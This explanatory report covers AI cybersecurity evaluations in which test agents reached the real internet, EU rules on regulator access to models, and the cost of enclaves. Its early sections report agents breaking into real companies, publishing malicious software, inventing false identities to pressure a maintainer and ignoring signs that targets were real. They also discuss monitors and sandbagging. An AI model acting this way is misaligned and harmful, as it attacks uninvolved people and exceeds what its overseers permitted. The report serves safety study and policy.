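The choice of tasks made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Removing impossible tasks beforehand would probably have prevented much of the trouble, but it would not have strengthened the barrier.

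OpenAI had also left out protections included in the versions its customers use. In later experiments, it found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven.

### Irregular's test environments

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs used environments built by Irregular. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which they must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but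 they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

| Model | What it reached | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's login details and a database with several hundred rows of real data | No, although it recognised in every run that the system was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran a malicious software package it had published, including a security company's scanner; then more of that company's systems | No; it suspected that the internet was real but talked itself out of it |
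| An internal research model (one run) | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Yes, once it had concluded that the target was real |

The earliest incidents dated from April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had detected anything.

Here the models became more reckless because they believed everything was a test, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better than normal when it suspects one. One of the fictional companies shared its name with a real website. A good simulation makes a model more likely to mistake a real target for a simulated one, because a model that expects convincing targets has less reason to stop when it meets a real one.

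Other developers had also used Irregular. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models, Muse Spark, internet access. The model got into another company's systems. ComplexDiscovery reports that OpenAI also disclosed a case at Irregular on 4 August. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's internal tests.

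Google's Gemini accessed three companies' systems in May, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Anthropic's incidents began in April, although the article suggests that Gemini's may have been the earliest. Google says its model stopped in all three cases. Google made sure the companies were told, but saw no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage (Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays The Guardian). Irregular had informed all four developers in late July, and Google was the last to go public (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

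Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". In a statement to which Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) refers, the company stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape". That is accurate, since there was no working barrier to escape from, but the intrusion was the same for the companies that suffered it. In August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

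Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluation of 10,000 runs would have a 35 per cent chance of at least one such intrusion. The rate could be much higher for a model that has a connection, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the 141,006 runs had one. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asks which models, dates and types of test the figure covers, and whether Anthropic can confirm that it found every incident.

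A misconfiguration is the easiest of these failures to prevent. A short program that tries to contact an outside address before each run would probably have revealed the open connection within seconds. Shared evaluators are a harder problem, because one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers.

### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

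In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference is a poor measure of how the two models generally behave because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Containment therefore also has to keep one run from influencing later ones, as OpenAI's 1,200 agents had already shown.

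The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. Scientific American notes that the agents never broke out of the sandbox. They used a connection that AISI had allowed, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference.

AISI had accepted the risk of an open connection when testing earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring of the evaluation and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means. The error explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had everything they needed.

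### New barriers, targets and monitors

All three organisations have since restricted network access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promises that high-risk tests will have no direct or indirect route to the internet, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of web material. Separate controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster will enforce this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes a sealed sandbox, connected only to the model, the default for outside testers as well. AISI will require its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

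A second barrier helps most when it doesn't share weaknesses with the first. If each of two barriers fails in one test in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together in one test in 10,000. But if both rely on the same piece of software, and that software fails in one test in 500, they will fail together at least 20 times as often. OpenAI's report therefore treats every service that a model can reach as a possible way round the barrier.

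Anthropic and AISI now want evaluators to check that every task has a solution. Evaluators can also avoid giving a fictional company a real company's address by using endings such as ".test" and ".example", which internet standards reserve for this sort of use. But the model can tell from those endings that it is in a test. An evaluator could instead register a realistic address and keep it for as long as the test is in use.

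Anthropic also wants prompts to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and encourages the model to treat real systems as simulated. Before an evaluation, outside testers should have the model try to escape the sandbox while offline and closely supervised. This should reveal ordinary weaknesses, but a model hiding its abilities could fail on purpose.

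Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment. It blocks any such attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this was an easy test because it had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

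False alarms matter because real incidents are rare. A monitor that caught all six of the bad runs among Anthropic's 141,006 but wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would raise about 141 false alarms. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take a person about 70 hours, while ending those runs automatically would lose only 0.1 per cent of the test runs. Automatic stopping is therefore the better first response, though it may cut off some of the most resourceful runs and make the model look less capable than it is.

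OpenAI relies on people to respond to severe alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 that the alarm is false. During the July attack, agents sent more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, so they could do a lot before that deadline. OpenAI is working on tools that would halt an evaluation if nobody responds. It is also writing clearer rules on who can approve a restart, which might have helped on 5 July.

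Monitoring by the developer would expose an outside evaluator's secret tests, just as the logs in a supervised room do. Anthropic's rules avoid this problem by making the evaluator responsible for monitoring, but they also call for monitoring the model's reasoning. Developers often hide the full reasoning from outsiders, so they would have to give evaluators more access for containment to work.

### Pauses in testing

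Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July because of a containment failure. Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause, and outside testers were working on unreleased models again by 31 August, under the new rules. The failure therefore interrupted outside testing for up to 39 days.

Both companies also interrupted some training, because models use tools in sandboxes during training too. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and said the security work had caused significant cost and delay.

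No outside party has fully checked either company's changes. Anthropic and AISI both said they planned to have METR review their incidents. The researchers who examined OpenAI's attack did not assess the company's planned fixes.

### Safety and realism

A sealed environment can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Real attackers look up documentation, download tools and study their targets online, and a model that can't do these things may fail at a task it could otherwise complete. A developer who relied on that result might release the model with weak safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular still considers internet access necessary to test hacking ability fully. Irregular sells such tests, but AISI gave a similar reason for its open connection.

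But many tests don't need the internet. An evaluator can test whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program by putting the program in the sandbox with stored copies of the usual tools and manuals. Anthropic went further and had another model simulate every tool's responses. The model it tested, which it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. A sealed test can therefore bring out this kind of behaviour without endangering anyone.

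Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in these simulations. That is only weak reassurance, because Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in Irregular's environment. Simulations, like replayed conversations, can easily miss rare behaviour, and the model may recognise them.

When a test does need a live network, the evaluator can rent servers from companies that agree to be attacked and block every other address. This setup leaves out the unpredictable people and websites of the open internet. But the volunteer who rejected the malicious code had never agreed to take part in AISI's test, and neither had the companies the models broke into. In its rules, Anthropic allows exceptions to the ban on internet access and says it will work with evaluators to see whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its agreed scope. Until they can, evaluators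 should probably accept a less realistic test and assume the model is somewhat more capable than its score suggests.

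## What regulators may demand, and what developers object to

Most outside evaluators can examine a closed model only if its developer agrees. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access, and a regulation of July 2026 lists what the Commission may ask for. Industry associations tried to shorten that list while the regulation was still a draft. They objected most to outsiders having the weights and to a rule that lets the Commission switch off a developer's logs.

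### Article 92

Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has already requested don't settle the matter. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.

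For either purpose, the Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

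Article 92 doesn't mention weights, servers or logs. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### What the Commission may ask for

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission issues a decision that sets the technical means, components, conditions and deadline for access. The table lists the kinds of access the decision may include. The regulation doesn't give the uses or locations of each kind, so the last two columns are inferences.

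| Access | What an evaluator could do with it | Where the work could take place |
|---|---|---|
| API | Send large sets of test prompts | Live service or mirror |
| Source code | See how filters, routing and serving software work | Clean room |
| Weights | Record internal activity, compute gradients, fine-tune | Clean room or enclave |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which weights and settings customers get | Live servers, at least in part |
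| Inspecting and modifying the system state | Change instructions, stored data or settings during a test | Mirror |
| Internal access, up to and beyond an employee's | Use internal tools and unreleased versions | The developer's premises |

The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the developer must make sure no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the work.

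The decision may also set minimum performance requirements, including throughput (requests handled in a given time) and latency (time per answer). Without them, a developer could grant access that is so slow it is nearly useless. Suppose an evaluation needs a million answers in 20 working days. Even if the test runs day and night for those four weeks, the system must handle about 25 requests a minute. With a cap of 10 a minute, the test would take 69 days. Latency matters more for agents, because each step has to wait for the one before. A task of 500 steps takes about 42 minutes at 5 seconds a step, and more than four hours at 30 seconds.

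The Commission may order the developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's access, but only as far as this is "necessary" to keep the evaluation sound and confidential.

### Who does the testing

The Commission may appoint independent experts to conduct an evaluation. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer. It must also consider earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, but every expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout.

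Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, which the Commission assesses before it appoints them. A developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons. The Commission may dismiss an expert if their security lapses, if their independence comes into serious doubt, or if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that they don't meet the Act's criteria.

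Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to find experts. It can publish a call and keep a standing list of suitable applicants, choose members of its scientific panel directly, or use a procedure in the EU's financial rules.

### Clean rooms and mirrors in the regulation

No article requires or excludes a clean room or a mirror. The Commission could make either a condition of access. A developer could propose a clean room but couldn't insist on it. A clean room that stopped evaluators from loading the software they needed would probably break the rule against hindering the work.

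The regulation describes something close to a clean team, though for another purpose. When the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the Act, the developer may want to see other companies' secrets in the case file. Article 8 normally restricts the unredacted documents to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can't be the developer's employees. The Commission may require them to read some documents on its premises. The Commission has no equally specific procedure for protecting model weights.

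In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. She considers access necessary but insufficient, because developers still decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose those decisions.

### Do regulators need the weights?

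The Commission published its draft in March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. BSA (2026), a software-industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to delete every reference to outsiders' access to weights. BSA argues that foreign states and organised criminals want to steal weights, and that regulators elsewhere expect developers to control them tightly. It also fears that countries with weaker legal protections would demand the same access.

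These are good reasons for precautions. They justify a ban only if the AI Office can do its job without the weights, and BSA claims that it can. BSA suggests an API that records every query, tests that officials and the developer run together, or "secure execution environments" that leave the weights in the developer's hands. But an evaluator in such an environment could analyse the weights without taking a copy, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The regulation refers to "access" to weights and doesn't explicitly require anyone to hand over a file. The two sides may therefore be closer than their language suggests, provided the environment lets evaluators do more than query the model.

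BSA seems to want less than that, since it says fine-tuning goes far beyond what a regulator needs. But brief fine-tuning is one of the main ways to reveal a skill that safety training has hidden. Recorded queries and joint tests would also let the developer see the test questions.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, defends the Commission's list in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Uuk cites METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance, and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. The example shows that an evaluator who sees only outputs can be unable to reach a firm conclusion. It is weaker evidence that evaluators need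 access to the weights, because Uuk says METR needed the model's internal reasoning in this case, which a developer could provide without exposing the weights.

The computer industry association CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to start with APIs and treat deeper access as a last resort. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) relies partly on the word "further" in Article 92, but the article allows access through APIs "or" further means and doesn't say that one must come first. CCIA Europe makes a better case when it argues that another part of the Act limits the AI Office to data strictly necessary for its work. If an API test would answer the question, a demand for weights would be hard to justify.

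### Changing a live model

BSA also asked the Commission to replace "modify system state" with "inspect system state". It argued that Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate a model, not to intervene in it, and that the draft might let officials alter a model while customers were using it.

That danger is real, as the effects of intrusive tests on a live service show, but removing the word "modify" would also rule out harmless experiments, such as changing the developer's standing instructions on a mirror, where no customers would be affected, to see whether the model still refuses a request. BSA could have asked the Commission to make any modifications on a separate copy, which would have met BSA's objection while still allowing the test.

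BSA's point about hosting is harder to answer. Many developers run their models on other companies' clouds and may have no right to let officials inspect those servers. Thousands of unrelated organisations may run copies of an open-weight model. BSA wanted to limit the duty to infrastructure that the developer owns or controls, with a separate procedure for cloud companies. The final text still refers simply to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. A mirror on the developer's own machines would avoid the problem for many tests, but not for a test of whether the mirror matches what the cloud company serves.

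### The argument about logs

CCIA Europe argues that switching off logs conflicts with Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risks. Logs record who used a system, and CCIA Europe says other laws, such as data protection law, may also require them. BSA adds that without logs a developer can't verify that officials used their access only for the stated purpose.

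Uuk considers the rule proportionate. A developer that could watch the Commission's tests might change the model's behaviour to suit them, and the Commission would then learn little about what other users get.

Both associations suggested ways to protect the tests while keeping logs. BSA proposed a logging protocol that the two sides would agree on, and CCIA Europe proposed confidentiality commitments and "controlled evaluation environments". Neither explained who could read the logs, which matters most to an evaluator with secret questions.

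The claim of a legal conflict seems too strong. As CCIA Europe describes it, Article 55 requires adequate protection but doesn't require a particular kind of log, so a developer could comply if other controls replaced the missing ones. If no adequate replacement existed, the developer would have a strong case, because a regulation that implements the Act can't override it. CCIA Europe uses this principle to object to another part of the draft.

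### What the consultation changed

PPC Land quotes the March draft at length, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the same provisions. Comparing these accounts and the April responses with the final regulation shows fairly clearly which parties got what they asked for.

| Request | Who made it | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Remove weights and source code | BSA | Both remain |
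| Remove "modify" | BSA | Remains, now "during interaction with the model" |
| Remove employee-level access | BSA | Remains, and access may go beyond it |
| Put API access first | CCIA Europe | No order of preference |
| Tie access to the purpose of the evaluation | BSA, CCIA Europe | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives" |
| Keep logs | BSA, CCIA Europe | "Disable and remove" became "disable" |
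| Require a dialogue before any demand | BSA | Still optional under Article 92 |
| Let developers object to an expert | CCIA Europe | They may submit reasoned observations |
| Require experts to delete data afterwards | CCIA Europe | No such duty in Article 3 |
| Give developers at least four weeks to answer the Commission's findings | CCIA Europe | At least 21 days, up from 14 |
| Make experts declare their interests | Uuk | Included |
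| Dismiss experts who lose their independence | Uuk | The Commission may do so, but doesn't have to |
| Guarantee access to versions without safety measures | Uuk | Not mentioned, though the open-ended list allows it |
| Publish a summary of each evaluation | Uuk | Not included |

Industry gained some procedural protection but lost on almost every question of access. The new limit on purpose helps developers, but it is weaker than "necessary and proportionate", the wording that another business group, AI & Partners, had suggested. The minimum latency and throughput requirements aren't in either account of the draft, so the Commission probably added them late. A change that matches a request doesn't prove the request caused it, since others also commented.

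### A secret test and a stolen password

Suppose the Commission wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Its experts have 5,000 secret prompts and need to record the model's internal activity, so they work in the developer's building on a machine that holds the weights. A thief steals one expert's password. The developer would need logs to detect the thief, but ordinary logs would also let it read the prompts.

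To protect the weights, the developer needs only a record of logins and of how many bytes leave the room. That record reveals almost nothing about the questions, so the Commission would struggle to show that disabling it was "necessary". But the record would not reveal the theft of a small secret, such as the model's width, and somebody would need to read the text to investigate that.

An encrypted log, as in a supervised room, would allow that, but anyone who held the whole key could read everything. To prevent this, the developer, the Commission and a third party could split the key so that any two of them can rebuild it. One method hides the key, K, in a straight line,

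f(x) = K + ax,

where a is a random number. The developer gets f(1), the Commission f(2) and the third party f(3). Suppose K is 7 and a is 5. The three shares are then 12, 17 and 22. Two points determine a line, so the developer and the third party can work out from 12 and 22 that the line rises by 5 at each step, and go back one step from 12 to find 7. One share alone fits a different line for every possible key. (Real systems use the remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing at all.)

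The developer could then open the log with the third party's agreement, even if the Commission refused. The Commission could also open it with the third party to clear an expert of suspicion. But the third party could also help the developer read the prompts without good reason, so a company that earns most of its money from AI developers would be a poor choice.

An encrypted log helps investigators after a theft but does not prevent one, so the third party would also need to watch the sessions live and be able to cut them off. The experts would send about 31 prompts an hour if they spread their 5,000 evenly over 160 working hours. If the third party had ten false alarms in that time and read ten minutes of the log after each one, it would see about 52 prompts, or 1 per cent of the test. The developer would see none of them if the third party told it only whether somebody had tried to steal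 something.

If the developer controlled the machine, it could still copy the prompts before the software encrypted them. The third party could run the machine instead, but the developer would then have to trust an outsider with the weights. A reasonable compromise would be a machine with attested logging software, kept in the developer's building, that neither side could open or change without the other.

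This arrangement would probably satisfy most of the concerns raised in April. The developer would have a record of the session and a way to stop theft, but it couldn't read the tests. The arrangement would also fit the regulation, because the Commission may order a developer to disable logs but doesn't have to. However, a law might require the developer itself to hold readable logs, and no log can show what an expert remembers after leaving.

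### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it and Meta declined. According to BSA, Measure 3.5 lets developers offer evaluators API access, testing on the developer's premises or "secure hardware environments" instead of the model weights.

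The code therefore treats supervised rooms and secure hardware as acceptable ways to give evaluators access. BSA concludes that the regulation should demand no more than the code does, but this doesn't follow. The code describes what a developer should ordinarily offer outside evaluators, while Article 92 applies when the AI Office suspects a systemic risk or has found the developer's documents inadequate.

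### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission first sought voluntary access to leading models. In May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, it welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the Commission still described this as "potential access" and didn't know which EU body would receive it. Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide its Mythos model.

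Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. This doesn't appear to have been an Article 92 evaluation, because the power to conduct those belongs to the Commission and its AI Office.

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent outside evaluations and post-release monitoring of models. Mondaq describes an evaluation under Article 92 as a possible next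 step if the answers are insufficient.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had also begun an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after models attacked outside companies during tests. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying investigations were also possible.

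In late November, three civil-society groups were still urging EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Their open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also asks the EU to build up its ability to verify developers' claims. One of the groups, Pour Demain, has designed an enclave for such evaluations. No Article 92 evaluation had been made public by then, so nobody outside the Commission knew how it would use its power over weights or logs.

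It is also unclear how early the Commission may step in. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and that specialists therefore doubt it covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would apply to a model in testing only if it left its test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission probably can't compel a developer to open a clean room for an unreleased model that has stayed contained. It would have to ask for voluntary access, or wait until the model was released or escaped.

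### Voluntary access and American rules

The British and American AI institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers, which can give the institutes access to models before release. Uuk cites their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 as an example. The institutes can negotiate a clean room or a promise not to log their prompts, but a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. The EU can fine a developer for refusing, though possibly only once the model is on the market.

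The accord that the White House and six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors but is also voluntary. Illinois has passed a law on audits. An audit requirement can make developers admit outsiders regularly, without waiting for a regulator to suspect a problem. But unless it also specifies what the auditor can access and who may read the logs, the developer and the auditor still have to settle those questions, which divided the two sides in Brussels.

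## What isolated environments cost

Cloud companies publish their prices for computers, and several teams have measured how much an enclave slows a model down. The other costs of an isolated environment are harder to measure because they are mostly people's time.

| Cost | Best figure found | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | About $49,000 for a server with eight recent GPUs for 30 days | Calculation from October 2026 rental prices |
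| Running overhead of an enclave | 1% to 70% more computing for the same work | Five teams, 2025 and 2026 |
| Engineering | No price; too much work to replace Gemini's proprietary functions | Trask and colleagues |
| Legal agreements and code review | No price; the main bottleneck in the Gemini trial | Trask and colleagues |
| Staff vetting | No figure found | – |
| Delay to release | No figure found | – |
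| Lost realism | No price; one kind of misbehaviour was about 21 times as common as predicted | Williams and colleagues' replay at OpenAI |

### One server for 30 days

An evaluator who reserves a server with eight GPUs for 30 days pays for 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours, whether or not the server is busy. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices on 1 October 2026 to $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for the newer B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At those prices, the month would cost $25,920 with H100s or $48,960 with B200s.

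GPU rental prices vary widely between providers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100s from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to about $11 at Google Cloud. A Russian article, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), gives August averages from the data company Silicon Data.

| GPU and price source | Per GPU-hour | 5,760 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| H100, cheapest marketplace, July | $1.38 | $7,949 |
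| H100, Silicon Data, August | about $3 | about $17,300 |
| H100, Nebius, October | $4.50 | $25,920 |
| H100, Google Cloud, July | $11.06 | about $63,700 |
| B200, Silicon Data, August | $5.50–5.80 | $31,680–33,408 |
| B200, Nebius, October | $8.50 | $48,960 |

A developer is unlikely to put secret weights on the cheapest of these machines, because it may know little about the host. If it uses its own servers, it pays no rent but loses the money they could have earned from other work.

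GPU rents have also risen during 2026, though the indexes differ on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites a 120 per cent rise for the B200 since January, while Silicon Data's figures show an increase from just under $5 to at most $5.80. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports a median of $5.45 for the newest GPUs in November, but that group includes a much cheaper gaming card.

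Sometimes no servers are available to rent. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that renting a whole H100 server cost up to 87,000 yuan a month (about $12,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar), and that a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month for three months couldn't find one.

### What enclaves add

Trask and colleagues write that their double-blind system runs with "less than 5% compute overhead", but they took this figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, and didn't measure it in the Gemini trial. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested the same type of Google machine as the trial used. An enclave needed 17.7 per cent more computing to do the same work with a 7-billion-weight model, and 21.1 per cent more with a 30-billion-weight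 one.

Two academic-led teams also tested single H100s. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) had some support from Intel, and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors at IBM. Company researchers tested newer GPUs in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), from Phala, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), from Confidential.ai. Both companies would gain if enclaves proved practical.

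The teams report their results in different ways, so the table converts every result to extra computing. If an enclave cuts a server's output by a share L, the same work takes 1/(1 − L) times as many GPU-hours. A loss of 39 per cent therefore means 64 per cent more computing.

| Team | Hardware | Work | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 7-billion-weight model | 4–9% |
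| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7- and 30-billion-weight models | 18% and 21% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models swapped in and out of memory | 45–70% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 120-billion-weight model, light traffic | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 26- to 35-billion-weight models, heavy traffic | 15–38% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 52–64% |
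| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 229-billion-weight model, tuned software | 3–4% |

Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so small differences between them are unreliable. An overhead under 5 per cent is clearly possible, but an evaluator who rents a machine and installs standard software may not achieve it.

The GPU itself hardly slows down. Yin and Wang found that a B300 did its arithmetic at 99.8 per cent of normal speed in an enclave. The delay arises because the system encrypts everything that passes between the main processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and in one test the software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text. That predicts an extra

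185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

per step. The measured time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, which is close. In an artificial test, bundling all of a step's commands into one cut the slowdown from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

This probably explains why the studies disagree about model size. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports an overhead close to zero for a 70-billion-weight model and a higher one for smaller models, whereas Wang and colleagues found a higher overhead for the larger of their two models. Among models that use all their weights for every word piece, larger ones keep the GPU busy for longer between commands, so the fixed delays matter less. Wang and colleagues' larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each piece. Yin and Wang also found higher overheads for models of this kind.

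Some evaluations load many models, for example to compare versions saved during training. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion weights into an enclave with standard software and 8.4 seconds with their own. At those speeds, loading 100 versions would take about eight hours with the standard software and 14 minutes with theirs.

For retraining, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that enclaves made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average. Even with tuned software, GPT-2 XL took three times as long to train as it did without protection. The researchers had to imitate the encryption between GPUs with their own programs because NVIDIA had not released the necessary drivers. Asad and Grunseid later tested the real encryption on eight B200s and lost only 10 to 13 per cent, so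 the earlier result is probably much too pessimistic for current hardware.

An enclave can also make a mirror less realistic under load. A single server that can handle one request a second and receives 0.8 a second has a mean response time of 5 seconds. If the enclave makes each request take 21 per cent longer, the server can handle only 0.826 a second, and by the queueing formula the mean response time rises to 1/(0.826 − 0.8), or nearly 40 seconds. An evaluator who tested capacity this way would badly underestimate the live service. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity at first and then testing with the actual workload.

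Small models may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that when an enclave handled few requests at once, running it on an H100 GPU could cost up to twice as much as running it on an ordinary processor for the same output.

### A model that needs several servers

Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight holds about 1.46 terabytes. A model with two trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 4 terabytes. It would fill most of three servers, and a fourth would leave room for the conversations in progress. At Nebius's rate, four servers cost $195,840 for 30 days.

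An evaluator running this work in enclaves would need the servers for about 31 days, at a cost of about $203,000, with the lowest overhead measured on eight B200s. With the highest overhead measured on one B200, the work would take about 49 days and cost about $321,000. Both estimates optimistically assume that spreading the model over several servers adds no further delay. Neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid measured traffic between servers, but Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. If that limit made the work take three times as long, it would cost nearly $590,000.

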